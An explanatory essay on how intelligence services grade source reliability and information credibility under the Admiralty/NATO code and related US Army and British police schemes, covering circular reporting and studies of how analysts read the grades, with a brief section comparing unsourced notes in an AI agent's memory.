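# Source grading and circular reporting in intelligence analysis, and what an AI agent's memory could take from them

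## What intelligence reports are and why they are graded

Intelligence analysts turn scattered information about other people's actions and plans into judgements that a government or military commander can act on. The information comes from informants, intercepted messages, satellites, prisoners and newspapers, and much of it is mistaken, out of date or deliberately false. Intelligence services therefore grade each incoming report. The best-known scheme, the Admiralty code (also called the NATO system), pairs a letter from A to F with a number from 1 to 6. The letter rates source reliability (how trustworthy the source is), and the number rates information credibility (how likely the item is to be true). A report marked B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true.

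NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security* (2016) distinguishes information from intelligence. Information is unprocessed data of every description, accurate or not, and intelligence is the product of collecting data for a purpose and processing it. NATO also warns commanders there that reports about their own forces are mostly factual, but reports about an adversary's forces and intentions often come from sources that their staff can hardly check, or cannot check at all.

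### The path of one report

In an invented example, a crane operator at a foreign port tells an intelligence officer that he unloaded a dozen long crates on Tuesday night while soldiers guarded the quay. He adds that a colleague told him the crates held missile parts.

The crane operator is the source. He knows what he saw, how dark it was, which part of the story he only heard, and whether he is talking for money, out of a grudge or from conviction. He does not know what else the service holds on the port, and probably does not know which question made the officer interested. He is also the origin of the information about the crates, meaning the first person it came from. The information about the missile parts originated with his colleague, or with somebody further back whom neither man could name.

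The officer is the collector, so she knows the crane operator's name, his record, what he earns from talking and how he behaved when they met. She did not see the quay, and she may see little of what other collectors have gathered about it. Her job is to write a raw report, a record of what the source said before any analyst draws conclusions from it. It describes the crane operator only in general terms, such as "a port worker with direct access". A careful officer records the crates separately from the colleague's remark about missiles. If she instead writes that missile parts arrived on Tuesday, no later reader can separate the two.

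The analyst receives this report along with many others, including a satellite picture of the quay, shipping records and a second informant's story. She can make comparisons that the source and the collector can't. But she has never met the crane operator, and to find out how he could tell soldiers from port police in the dark, she has to send a question back through the collector. She also can't tell from the text whether the second informant drinks with the same colleague.

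The decision-maker, at the end of the chain, reads an assessment, which is an analyst's conclusion drawn from reports, with a stated probability or confidence. The analyst might rate the arrival of missile components at the port as likely, with moderate confidence. The decision-maker no longer sees the crane operator's part in this, and perhaps not the raw report either. Some of this detail is left out deliberately, because NATO wants its intelligence products to be brief and confined to the question asked. Under NATO's 2016 doctrine, the commander is still ultimately responsible for intelligence, despite being the person in the chain furthest from the original source.

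### Where grading comes in the work

The ratification draft of Edition B of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (AJP-2.1) lists five steps between the raw report and the assessment, in order: collation, evaluation, analysis, integration and interpretation. The steps can overlap, and collectors may go out again if a gap turns up late.

During collation, staff log the crane operator's report, group it with others on the same port or missile programme, and tag it with times, coordinates and identifier codes so that a later search will find it. NATO expects software to take over more of this, but still sees a role for a person in sifting and comparing.

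The next step is evaluation, in which an evaluator gives the item its letter and its number. The evaluator must judge each independently, so that a trusted source does not make an implausible story seem more credible, and a plausible story does not make a poor source seem more reliable. The evaluator should also consider access, which is whether the source was in a position to know the thing reported. A crane operator, for example, has good access to crates but poor access to their contents. NATO concedes that the result rests partly on subjective judgement, though for information from a sensor the evaluator can draw on the known accuracy of the equipment. Not every item needs a formal grade, but NATO expects analysts who skip it to go through the same evaluation in their heads.

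There are good reasons to evaluate reports at this stage. The number depends on comparison with other information, so the evaluator needs the related reports already gathered. Anyone building an argument on a report should also know beforehand how far to rely on it. One drawback is that the collector knows the source's record best, while analysts usually hold more of the material for comparison, and one evaluator may not have a full view of both. The analyst who reads the grade is also often not the person who assigned it.

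In NATO's sense, analysis means finding the significant facts in the graded material and drawing deductions from them. For example, the soldiers on the quay might turn out to belong to a unit that also guards a missile depot. Integration arranges such deductions into a pattern, such as a third guarded delivery since the spring. NATO's 2016 doctrine puts analysis and integration under one heading, and an analyst at work might not notice moving from one to the other. In the last step, interpretation, someone judges what the pattern means against everything else the service knows, and states how probable the conclusion is and how much confidence it deserves.

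The letter grade assigned during evaluation helps determine the confidence rating that the commander reads. In the AJP-2.1 draft, "likely" means a probability of 60 to 90 per cent, and confidence is rated separately as high, moderate or low. Confidence is low when the information is fragmentary or comes from collectors or sensors of dubious reliability. If the letter grade was too generous, the assessment will reflect that mistake, and the commander won't be able to tell from the wording.

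At the interpretation stage, NATO also tells analysts to consider the source's motives and objectives. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow when the analyst does not know who the source is.

### Why the analyst rarely knows the source

Services hide their sources from most of their own staff, because each extra person who can open the crane operator's file makes it more likely that his name will leak. If it does, he could be imprisoned or killed, and the service could lose its view of the port. It may be worse if the adversary discovers him, leaves him in place and feeds him false stories to pass on. Technical collection carries similar risks, since people who learn that a telephone line is tapped will stop talking on it or start lying on it. According to NATO's AJP-2.1 draft, a particular means of collection may supply unique information, which makes the danger of exposure a fundamental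 concern for the agency that runs it and may limit how widely the agency can share the results.

This protection also keeps useful information from the analyst. With the source's name, she could find out how he got his job, whether he has sold stories to another service, and whether he was also behind last month's report from the same port. Without it, she has little more than the text. A grade substitutes for the missing knowledge. Someone who knows the source judges his record and passes on only that judgement. The analyst can see from a B that his earlier reports were mostly accurate, and the grade contains nothing an adversary could use to trace him.

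Occasionally, even the intelligence staff don't know who a source is. In *Scientific Intelligence*, a British scientific intelligence officer recalls that many casual sources came forward after the Second World War broke out, most of them with useless information. One exception was an anonymous letter to the British naval attaché in Oslo, which contained information of remarkable interest. Nobody in the chain could have vouched for the writer. The code uses the letter F for a source whose reliability nobody can judge, and staff can still use the number to grade whatever they can establish about the contents.

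Throwing away doubtful reports can mean losing accurate ones, as a case in *The Admiralty Code* (Hanson, 2015) shows. In November 1941 the Australian cruiser HMAS *Sydney* sank with her whole crew after a fight with the *Kormoran*, a German raider disguised as a merchant ship. The only witnesses were the *Kormoran*'s survivors, now prisoners, and their interrogators had given them a reason to lie by threatening them with war crimes charges. Parts of their account also looked incredible, above all the claim that *Sydney* had come within easy torpedo range of a suspicious ship, against her own navy's procedures. Hanson, applying the code in hindsight, thinks a D or an E would have been a fair letter for these men. For decades people searched for the wrecks far from the position the German captain had given. In 2008 a team under the marine scientist David Mearns started from the captain's account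 and found the *Kormoran* where he had said she was, with *Sydney* 11.4 nautical miles away.

Hanson considers the long public doubt reasonable given the evidence at the time, and it probably was. Still, a poor grade differs from a rejection because the report stays in the file with its doubts attached, and someone can raise the grade when new evidence turns up. But a poor grade also discourages people from looking, so keeping the report on file would not have been enough to find the ships.

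A two-character grade does not show whether the source saw the event or heard about it, unless the text of the report makes that plain, or whether two B2 reports come from the same person. NATO notes in the AJP-2.1 draft that many intermediate units may re-transmit a single-source report, causing circular reporting, in which one origin reaches the analyst by several routes and looks like several sources. Circular reporting is harder to spot when sources are hidden, as analysts learned with Curveball, the source behind the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants.

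### Where the code came from

The name refers to the Admiralty, the department that ran the British navy. Hanson writes that the Admiralty was the first to use the code, for evidence in naval intelligence, but he gives no date and cites no historical document. Later researchers have cited his article, among others, for the claim that the Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code during the Second World War, though his article does not mention the war. Citations can mislead in much the same way as re-transmitted reports, because a date that appears in several articles may come from a single source, or be credited to a source that never contained it.

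The usual attribution of the scheme to John Godfrey, the division's director, goes back to Ewen Montagu, who served there during the war. pangearesearch's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* dates the code to 1939, when the director needed to evaluate a large number of reports from ships, agents and allied services without attaching long written caveats to each. The reason and the year are believable, but it cites no Admiralty document for them. Without a dated document from the division, it is also hard to rule out that Godfrey's staff tidied up an older practice.

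The code's British naval origin is therefore reasonably certain, and it probably dates from around the start of the war, though the exact year is unproven. Its later spread is easier to trace. Researchers list a 1951 US Army publication among the documents that use the code, and by 1975 an American experiment was testing how army captains interpreted its grades. A 2003 NATO standard included the code, and a grade of 1 still meant that other sources had confirmed the item. The AJP-2.1 draft labels that grade "Completely credible", which is a looser description. Hanson also cites a 2006 US Army field manual and police departments that grade their informants the same way.

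### An agent's notes to itself

AI agents can be in a position similar to the analyst's. An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, often across several sessions. It relies on agent memory, which consists of notes, summaries and records that the agent stores and later reads back as input. Suppose an agent working on a program reads a forum post claiming that a library can no longer open an old file format, and writes "library does not support old format" in its notes. Three weeks later, in a new session, the agent reads that line without the forum post in its input. The line would look the same if it had come from the library's official documentation or from a wrong guess by the model. The source is missing because the agent never recorded it, whereas an intelligence service hides its crane operator's identity to protect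 the source. Even if both sessions use the same model, the later one has only a statement without evidence. What would the note have to contain for the later session to judge how far to rely on it?

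## How to grade a source and a report on the two scales

Intelligence services settled this for their own reports by agreeing in advance on what each letter and number means. NATO's wording from January 2003 is in STANAG 2511, a standardisation agreement on intelligence reports, and Valentina Dragos copied the definitions from it into a working group's online forum. Her copy has a few typos, but all its labels except the one for grade 1 match the twelve in the later AJP-2.1 draft. In the table, "target" means the person, unit or country that the service is watching.

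| Grade | Label in 2003 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A long-tested source that staff can depend on |
| B | Usually reliable | The source has done well before, but some doubt remains in the case at hand |
| C | Fairly reliable | The service has used the source now and then, enough for some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | The service has used the source, and it was unreliable more often than not |
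| E | Unreliable | The service has used the source, and it deserves no confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | The service has never used the source |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The item certainly comes from a different source than what the service already holds on the subject |
| 2 | Probably true | Nobody can guarantee that the source is independent, but the number and quality of earlier reports make the item likely enough |
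| 3 | Possibly true | There is too little confirmation for a better grade, but the item fits the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | The item tends to conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | The item flatly contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | The service knows nothing to compare the item with, and no other grade would be accurate |

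### F and 6 mean that nobody can tell

Grades A to E run from best to worst, as do grades 1 to 5. F and 6 are outside that order, but they look like the worst grades because they come last. Sorting sources by letter therefore puts a brand-new informant below a proven liar. *FM 2-22.3* (2006), the US Army's manual for soldiers who collect information from people, warns beside the scales that an F need not mean the source is untrustworthy and a 6 need not mean the information is false. A 6 usually means the information is completely new.

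An E source is one the service has tried and found worthless. The service knows nothing about an F source, so it should try to find out more. The Oslo letter, for example, came from an F source.

Hanson's D or E for the *Kormoran* prisoners does not fit the 2003 wording, because both grades require a history of use and these men had none. The US Army also requires an F for a source without previous reporting. The prisoners' motive to lie is a good reason for a low grade, but under the 2003 definitions a motive counts only once it has shown up in the source's reports. An evaluator who follows them has to give an F and describe the motive in the text.

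### Working through a grade

Suppose the crane operator has sent in twenty reports over the years. The evaluator starts with his record, because the letter depends on it. She finds that staff were able to check eight of them against later events, and six of the eight were right.

The 2003 definitions give her no percentages. The closest they come to a threshold is D, for a source who is unreliable more often than not, and six correct reports out of eight is well above that. She chooses a B. A colleague who worries about the twelve unchecked reports might choose a C, and both grades fit the definitions. The label for C suggests a middling source, but its definition describes one that the service has used only occasionally, so a man with three reports, all correct, could be a C.

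The record is also reliable only if the checks behind it were independent of the source. If staff confirmed those six reports against stories that came from the crane operator by another route, the confirmations don't support his B.

NATO does not explain in the AJP-2.1 draft whether poor access should lower the letter, the number or neither, and access does not appear in the 2003 definitions. It seems better to leave the letter alone and write in the text how the source could have known. The definition of B gives some support for lowering the letter, since it allows doubt in a particular case. But if the crane operator's letter dropped whenever he reported on something other than cranes, it would no longer show his record, and the next evaluator would have to guess whether a C meant that he was less reliable or had poorer access. Equipment raises the same problem, since a coastal radar may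 measure distance very accurately and still be useless for telling a trawler from a patrol boat.

The evaluator chooses the number by comparing the item with what the service already holds. An item that conflicts with nothing can get a 3, one that conflicts somewhat gets a 4, and one that conflicts flatly gets a 5. The number therefore depends on what is in the file at the time, and the file can be wrong. If a navy has always kept its submarines in one bay, the first accurate report of a submarine somewhere else will get a 4 or a 5. That grade isn't a mistake, but the evaluator needs to revisit it when more information comes in.

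Last, she checks whether the item has also come from another source. Under the 2003 wording, she can give it a 1 only if she is certain that it comes from a different source than the information on file. (Taken literally, the definition doesn't require the two to agree. Only the label, "Confirmed by other sources", implies that.) If earlier reports make the item likely but she can't rule out a shared source, she can give it no better than a 2. An item that nobody has reported before will normally get no better than a 3, however trustworthy the person who brought it.

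The evaluator then writes the letter and number side by side. In NATO's 2003 example, one item from a source is graded B2 and another from the same source B6. Thirty-six pairs are possible, and researchers have tested how readers interpret them. The evaluator is supposed to use whichever pair results, even if it looks odd.

### How grade 1 changed

Along with the new label for grade 1, "Completely credible", NATO's AJP-2.1 draft has no definitions of the individual grades, only their labels.

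"Confirmed by other sources" meant that a second source existed and that somebody had checked it was a different one. "Completely credible" means that the evaluator strongly believes the item. She might believe it because two unconnected people reported it, or because one trusted person told a detailed and convincing story. In the second case, the source's letter grade has probably influenced the item's number, which NATO forbids in the paragraph just above the table.

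Grade 2 also loses something, although its label is the same. In 2003 it covered items that looked well supported but whose support might all come from one source, so a reader who saw a 2 could suspect this weakness. Without the definitions, a 2 only means slightly less confidence than a 1. NATO warns about circular reporting in the same draft, so it is a pity that it dropped the one definition that made evaluators look for it.

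The new label has some merit, because the old scale mixed confirmation (grade 1) with plausibility (grades 3 to 5). A sharp photograph of a warship at her berth could not get a 1 without a second source, though hardly anyone would doubt it. Confirmation isn't proof either, because two independent observers can both be fooled by the same wooden decoy. Still, I expect an evaluator to be better at answering "did this also come from somewhere else?" than "is this completely or probably credible?", and under the old wording she had to answer the first question.

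The draft has no exact date. A standards catalogue lists an edition of NATO's AJP-2.1 from 6 June 2016 whose statement of purpose matches the draft's word for word, so the draft very probably became that edition. The catalogue marks the 2016 edition as inactive and lists two later versions, from 30 November 2021 and 4 May 2022, both restricted. Another catalogue still lists as current the 2016 agreement by which NATO members accept the doctrine, but the doctrine's text may have changed since. The newest wording of grade 1 is therefore not public, and NATO may have restored the old label or defined the new one. The catalogue entry for NATO's *Intelligence Procedures* (2002), an earlier version of the 2016 agreement, also lists a version from 2005, so the label could have changed at any point between 2003 and 2016.

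*Admiralty Scale*, a set of tags for storing the grades in software, still uses the old label for a 1, "Confirmed by other sources". A 1 from such a system could therefore mean something different from a 1 from a NATO headquarters, and a reader can't tell which meaning applies from the number alone.

### The US Army and the British police

The US Army's *FM 2-22.3* uses the same letters and numbers but applies different tests. The letter depends on how much doubt there is about the source's authenticity, trustworthiness and competency, and on the source's history. The number depends on whether independent sources have confirmed the item, whether it is logical in itself, and whether it agrees with other information. An item that meets all three tests gets a 1. An unconfirmed item gets a 2 if it is logical and consistent with other information, and a 3 if it is reasonably logical and agrees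 with some of the other information. An item that is possible but not logical gets a 4 if the service has no other information on the subject. An illogical item that other information contradicts gets a 5.

These rows leave gaps, such as a logical report that other information contradicts. The Army's table also labels a 5 "Improbable", but the paragraph above the table defines a 5 as information considered false, which is much stronger.

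Grade 2 is the difference most likely to mislead an ally. The US Army gives a 2 to a single unconfirmed report that makes sense and fits the picture. Under NATO's 2003 wording, the same report would usually be a 3, because a 2 requires a body of earlier reports that make the item likely. Two officers using different definitions could exchange a report graded B2, each assuming the other meant the same thing by it.

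British police use a different scheme called 3×5×2, set out in *Completing an intelligence report* (2026) by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. A number from 1 to 3 grades the source, a letter from A to E grades the information, and one of two further codes governs sharing. NATO's scheme uses a letter for the source and a number for the information, so the two are easy to confuse. On the blank form in the College's *Intelligence report example (Appendix A)* (2026), "A1" is an instruction that officers may develop the intelligence covertly.

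A source is a 1 (reliable) if he is competent and his past intelligence has generally been right. A 2 (untested) covers new sources, sources whose information nobody has substantiated, and anonymous callers. A 3 (not reliable) requires reasonable grounds for doubt, which can include motive, and staff must record the reasons. Because motive counts here, as it does not in NATO's 2003 definitions, the *Kormoran*'s survivors could have been graded 3 from the start. The College tells staff to mark a source as not reliable if he fails the test of either competence or past accuracy, but a new source has no past to test. The College plainly intends him to be a 2, but an officer who read the wording very literally could grade him 3.

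The police letter mostly records how the source came to know something:

- A: the source knows it at first hand.
- B: somebody told the source, and separate intelligence graded A backs it up.
- C: somebody told the source, and nothing backs it up.
- D: there is no means of assessing it.
- E: there is reason to believe it is false.

For a B, staff must make sure that the supporting information does not come from the same original source. This keeps the independence test that NATO's draft dropped, but only for second-hand information, since a first-hand account gets an A whether or not anyone else confirms it. The College of Policing also forbids officers to reveal in the body of a report how close the source was to the events, so the letter may be the only sign a reader gets that the information is hearsay. The same grades appear in its *Intelligence report* (2015), which also mentions an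 older 5x5x5 system that officers may still find in historic files.

### Four reports, graded

The table applies all three sets of rules to four invented reports from the port.

| Report | NATO, 2003 wording | US Army | British police |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted harbour pilot says he took a freighter out to sea, but a satellite picture shows her at her berth | A5 or A4 | A5, as the nearest fit | 1A, or 1E if officers think it false |
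| A known forger reports a fire he can see at the fuel depot, and a satellite picture later shows burnt tanks | E1 | E1 | 3A |
| A ship's cook, never used before, says he saw his ship load drums of a chemical | F3, F4 or F6 | F6 | 2A |
| The crane operator passes on a colleague's remark that the crates held missile parts | B3 or F3 | B3 | 1C |

The harbour pilot has reported for nine years, and every report that staff could check was accurate, so he is an A. He also claims direct access, since he says he stood on the freighter's bridge on Sunday night. But a satellite photographed a ship of the same length at the berth at noon on Monday, which contradicts his report that the freighter had left, so the report gets a 5. A second evaluator might prefer a 4, because the picture shows the ship's length but not her name. Neither evaluator should lower the pilot's letter yet, but an A5 is a good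 reason to order another picture. If the ship in the picture is a sister ship that came in before dawn, his record is still clean and the number should improve. If the freighter never left, he should lose his A.

The forger has twice sold the service false documents, so the evaluator grades him E. He telephones at eleven on Saturday night to say that the fuel depot is burning. With nothing on file about a fire, she might first grade his report 6. At dawn a satellite picture shows burnt tanks, and since neither source could have copied the other, she changes the grade to 1. If he had called on Monday and the file held only Sunday's newspaper report of the fire, she could grade his report no better than 2, because he could have read the same newspaper.

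He also claims that rebels started the fire. The picture is no evidence for or against that, so she enters it separately, perhaps as an E6. If she left both claims in one report, the claim about the rebels would also be graded 1, though the picture confirms only the fire. A practised liar may well mix in something true to make a false claim look confirmed.

Everyone should agree that the cook is an F. The number is harder, because it depends on whether the evaluator compares the drums with the port's usual trade or the ship's. The port ships industrial chemicals every week, which suggests a 3. The cook's own ship has carried nothing but grain for years, which suggests a 4. An evaluator who thinks the service knows too little about either could choose a 6, though NATO wanted a 6 only where no other grade would be accurate. The 3 looks the most encouraging of these, but it rests on little more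 than the lack of any conflict between the drums and the port's usual trade.

The crane operator's remark about missile parts is hearsay from a good source, which the 2003 definitions don't cover. He is graded B, and the remark is consistent enough with the soldiers on the quay for a 3. But B3 suggests that a usually reliable man knew this himself, when the only person who might have known was his colleague, an F. Grading the colleague instead gives F3, which leaves out that a reliable man passed the remark on. If, say, the operator repeats things correctly nine times in ten, his colleague is right half the time, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the chance that the remark was true and reached the officer intact is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent. A reader who knew that six of the operator's eight checked reports were right might have expected something closer to 75 per cent.

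The police grade, 1C, works better here because it shows separately that the source is good and that the knowledge is second-hand, though it doesn't show how likely the remark is to be true. With the Admiralty code, the evaluator would do best to note beside the separate entry for the missile parts that the source heard this from a colleague whose access is unknown. The choice between B and F then matters less, as long as that note stays with the grade.

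## What the grades tell their readers

A grade is useful only if evaluators assign it by the rules and readers understand it in much the same way. Researchers working for the US Army began testing both in the 1960s. The results were poor enough that one researcher proposed replacing the letter and number with a single probability.

### How evaluators assign the grades

Samet's *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975) summarises a study by J. D. Baker, J. M. McKendry and D. J. Mace (1968) of the grades on spot reports, the short messages that units send about something they have just observed, in an Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports carried any grade. In 87 per cent of the ratings given, the letter and number matched in rank (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), though these are only six of the thirty-six possible pairs.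 B2 alone accounted for 74 per cent of ratings, so a reader could have guessed the grade on a graded report correctly about three times in four.

Some matching is expected, because reliable sources mostly report true things. But evaluators may also have chosen the letter and then picked the number beside it, or used B2 as a grade that nobody would question. The exercise can't separate these explanations. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) cites later work suggesting that evaluators use the letter as a cue for the number, but not the other way round.

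Baker and Mace then compared the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the course's official answers. The officers chose a different letter roughly one time in seven and a different number about half the time. Baker and Mace also tried a flow chart that led officers to the appropriate grade through simple questions, but it didn't improve the ratings. The official answers were only the instructors' opinion, and an officer who disagreed may sometimes have had a good reason. Still, disagreement on about half the numbers is a lot for a scale with six values. The flow chart's failure suggests that the officers' difficulty was not in remembering the steps, and they may have answered the simple questions differently too.

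### What 37 officers took the grades to mean

Samet, at the Army's research institute for the behavioural sciences, studied the readers by giving Army captains the same paper tasks twice, two weeks apart, near the end of their intelligence career course. Forty-nine officers attended both sessions, but he discarded the answers of 12 because some made no sense. Twenty-one of the remaining 37 had used the scales in their work. They got 64 per cent right on a quiz about the wording of the labels, then reread the manual before starting the main tasks.

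In one task, each officer imagined a report that his camp would be attacked the next day. He saw only one of the report's two grades and estimated the probability of the attack. The average estimates were 86, 73, 57, 36 and 18 per cent for the letters A to E, and 93, 79, 61, 38 and 21 per cent for the numbers 1 to 5. Samet left out F and 6 because they give a reader no basis for an estimate.

The officers also estimated the probability for every combination of letter and number. The table gives their average answers, rounded to the nearest five per cent.

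| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| **2** | 85 | 80 | 75 | 65 | 55 |
| **3** | 75 | 65 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| **4** | 55 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| **5** | 40 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 |

The averages hide large differences between officers. Estimates for both a C and a 3 ran from 40 to 80 per cent, and at least one officer put a D, "Not usually reliable", at 70 per cent. Among the pairs, E1 had the widest range, from about a third to complete certainty. The officers agreed much more on the order of the 25 pairs, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between any two officers (1 would mean identical orders). An evaluator can therefore expect any reader to believe a B2 more than a C3, but can't expect two readers to agree on whether a C3 is good enough to act on.

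Some of the spread may come from the task rather than the scales. The officers had no information about how common attacks were, and the probability of an event depends on that as well as on the quality of the report. A B2 report that a supply ship has docked on its usual day should be more believable than a B2 report that a general has defected. So no table can convert grades into probabilities for every subject, and Samet's averages apply to a report of an attack on a camp.

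The number mattered more to the officers than the letter. A number one grade worse lowered their estimate by about 15 percentage points on average, and a letter one grade worse lowered it by about 7. In another task, Samet told them that the enemy would attack one of two camps and gave them a report for each. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number. Officers chose the camp whose report had the better number 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second. When Samet asked which grade they would keep if they could have only one, 35 of the 37 chose the number.

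He also tested whether the officers thought of the two grades as independent. They imagined that a computer fault had deleted one grade from a report, and guessed what it had been from the other. Ten of the 37 answered as if the remaining grade gave no clue, with all six possibilities equally likely. The other 27 expected the two grades to match. Given a C, for instance, they thought a 3 most likely and the other numbers less likely the further they were from 3.

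Samet counts the ten as the officers who followed the manual, and concludes that logic and evidence are both against treating the axes as independent. But under the manual's rule, as under NATO's, an evaluator should not let one grade decide the other. Even if she follows it perfectly, A sources will earn more 1s and 2s than E sources, because they are right more often. So the 27 officers could expect matching grades without anyone having broken the rule. The answers to a later question are better evidence against the rule, because 24 of the 37 officers said they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

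### Consistent averages, inconsistent choices

Samet concluded that each officer interpreted the grades fairly consistently, even though officers differed from one another. Kelly and colleagues cite his work for nearly the opposite. They write that the answers were ambiguous or inconsistent in a third of the comparisons between two of his tasks, and that the vast majority of officers were inconsistent at least some of the time. The one-third figure does not appear in Samet's Army report and probably comes from another account of the same experiment.

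Both can be true because they compare different things. Samet repeated each task after two weeks and found no significant change in the average answers. He also found that an officer's estimates for single grades predicted his estimates for pairs very well. The one-third figure compares an officer's choices between the two camps with the probabilities he gave the same grades. An officer was inconsistent if he chose the A3 camp over the C1 camp but gave C1 the higher probability. If he gave both grades the same probability, the result was ambiguous.

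The camp task was also bound to reveal small changes of mind, because every choice was between a grade with a better letter and one with a better number. On average, the officers rated A3 and C2 as equally likely to be true, at 74 per cent. An officer who changed his rating of one of them by two points could reverse his choice, even though his overall pattern of answers stayed almost the same.

Samet's comparison of the two sessions is also weaker evidence about individuals than it seems, because it tests whether the group's average moved, and officers who raised their estimates could cancel out those who lowered theirs. A rough calculation from his variance table suggests that an officer's average estimate over all 25 pairs typically moved by about ten percentage points in two weeks, only slightly less than the typical difference between two officers in the same session. Discarding 12 people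 for incoherent answers will also have made the rest look steadier. The officers were consistent mainly in how they ranked the grades and in their preference for the number.

### When the letter and the number conflict

Grades such as the harbour pilot's A5 and the forger's E1 should be the hardest to interpret, because one half is favourable and the other unfavourable. Kelly and colleagues describe two small experiments in which David Mandel and colleagues (2023) tested this on 57 intelligence analysts. The analysts estimated how likely information with a given grade was to be accurate. When they rated the same grade twice, their two estimates were closer together if its letter and number matched, as in A1 or E5, than if they conflicted, as in A5 or E1. Unlike Samet's officers, the analysts showed no sign of giving more weight to the number than to the letter.

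Three of the four researchers and Kelly then repeated the work with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each participant rated six grades from 0 to 100 for accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and how likely they would be to use the information. They rated everything except trustworthiness twice.

The team also replaced the formula for scoring the difference between a person's two answers. The 2023 formula tended to give lower error scores to answers near either end of the scale, where answers to A1 and E5 usually fall. (Two answers that average 95 can be at most 10 points apart, but two that average 50 can be 100 apart.) The new formula counts a gap somewhat more heavily near the ends than in the middle. Under the new formula, the analysts were least consistent on the matching pairs and most consistent on partly matching ones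 such as A3. Members of the public were again more consistent on partly matching pairs than on conflicting ones, but their consistency on matching pairs did not differ significantly from either.

The original finding also disappeared in the rescored 2023 data. The average error was 0.30 for matching pairs, 0.23 for conflicting pairs and 0.20 for partly matching ones.

The new formula has a bias of its own, so its results do not show that matching grades confuse people. In the 2023 data C3, a matching pair from the middle of the scale, had an error of only 0.16. The average of 0.30 must therefore come from A1 and E5, whose errors work out at about 0.37. A fairer test compares C3 with A5 and E1, since readers tend to give all three middling probabilities. The errors for A5 and E1 were 0.21 and 0.24, and only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Conflicting grades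 may well be harder to read, but the 2023 result does not prove it. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and propose a large study that holds the average answer constant.

The comparison between A5 and E1 also bears on whether readers give more weight to the letter or the number. Kelly's analysts thought E1 more likely to be accurate than A5, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They did not distinguish between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3, and the public did not distinguish between the grades in any of the three pairs. The analysts' experiment alone included twelve comparisons of this kind, so one modest difference is weak evidence that the number counts for more.

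Samet's officers had put E1 at about 75 per cent and A5 at 38. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Samet's officers saw the grades attached to a concrete report about an attack, while their own participants saw grades alone. Another possible reason is that Samet's officers read a 1 as "Confirmed by other sources", while Kelly's participants read it as "Completely credible". An unreliable source's story is easy to believe when other people have confirmed it, but it is much less clear what to make of one that is only labelled completely credible. If the label is the reason, NATO's new wording has made the number less persuasive when it conflicts with the letter. An experiment could test this by giving the two labels to otherwise identical groups.

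The wording of the question also mattered. When asked how trustworthy the information was, the same analysts rated A5 above E1, and they preferred the better source in the other two comparisons too. A headquarters that asks its staff how much they trust a report may therefore get a different ranking than if it asked how likely the report is to be true. Asking how likely it is to be true is probably more useful, because rated accuracy was the only rating that consistently predicted whether participants would use the information.

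### One probability in place of two grades

Daniel Irwin and David Mandel (2019) bring together the criticisms of the code. They argue that its words are vague, that its standards don't define the criteria for choosing a grade, and that the two axes influence each other although the rules require them to be independent. They want evaluators to state a numerical probability that the information is accurate, and they offer a list of questions to help evaluators reach it.

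The complaint about vague words has the best support, since Samet's officers took "Fairly reliable" to mean anything from 40 to 80 per cent. Undefined criteria would explain why officers on the course so often disagreed with the official number, but so would bad training. The axes do influence each other, but for the reasons given above it is hard to say how much of that is a fault. The list of questions may not help, because Baker and Mace's flow chart was also a list of questions and it did not help. A looser list that makes the evaluator think about access and motive might do better, but it needs to be tested in the same way.

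Samet had proposed in 1975 that evaluators consider everything available, including the source's record, supporting and conflicting reports and the circumstances, and give a single likelihood that the report is true. He cites a 1970 letter from NATO's intelligence staff that favoured a numerical system because it would suit both manual and automated work and be equally clear in every language. A computer could also use the numbers directly in its calculations. Of the 37 officers in his experiment, 21 favoured a single scale and 16 did not. Only 11 wanted a single scale, if there had to be one, to use numbers without words.

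Percentages also make an evaluator more accountable than grades do. If she gives 80 per cent to each of a hundred reports, about eighty should turn out to be true, and staff can test this on the reports they are later able to check. They can't test a 2 this way, because "Probably true" doesn't specify a proportion. Samet thought the main obstacle to his scheme was that evaluators might not be able to achieve this kind of accuracy, and he recommended training them with regular feedback on their results. A percentage can also give a false sense of precision. Two evaluators who disagree about what a 3 means may disagree just as much about whether to write 45 or 75, but readers will at least be able to see the disagreement. Mandel and Irwin (2024) suggest combining judgements from several people, which should reduce the effect of any one evaluator's habits.

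The best argument for keeping two axes is that a merged number doesn't show why a report is doubtful. Samet's officers gave A5 an average of 38 per cent and E3 an average of 40. Suppose the A5 is the harbour pilot's report about the freighter, and the E3 is a plausible story from the forger. The analyst should check the pilot's report by ordering another satellite picture, but for the forger's story she should look for another source, because more detail from him wouldn't make it much more credible. If both reports arrive marked "40 per cent", she can't tell which to do.

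Separate grades are also easier to correct. If the service learns that a B source has been lying for a year, staff can lower his letter and recheck whatever relied on it. With a merged figure of 70 per cent, someone has to work out how much came from his reputation and how much from other evidence, and the person who wrote the figure may not remember.

Merging can lead to double counting as well. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a ship has arrived, and two unconnected sources report that it has. If either report alone would raise the probability to 60 per cent, the two together raise it to 69. An evaluator who considers all the evidence for each report will mark both of them 69. An analyst who then combines the two marks as if each described one report alone gets about 84 per cent, because each report has been counted twice. The Admiralty code's number has the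 same weakness because it also depends on other reports, though the letter largely avoids it.

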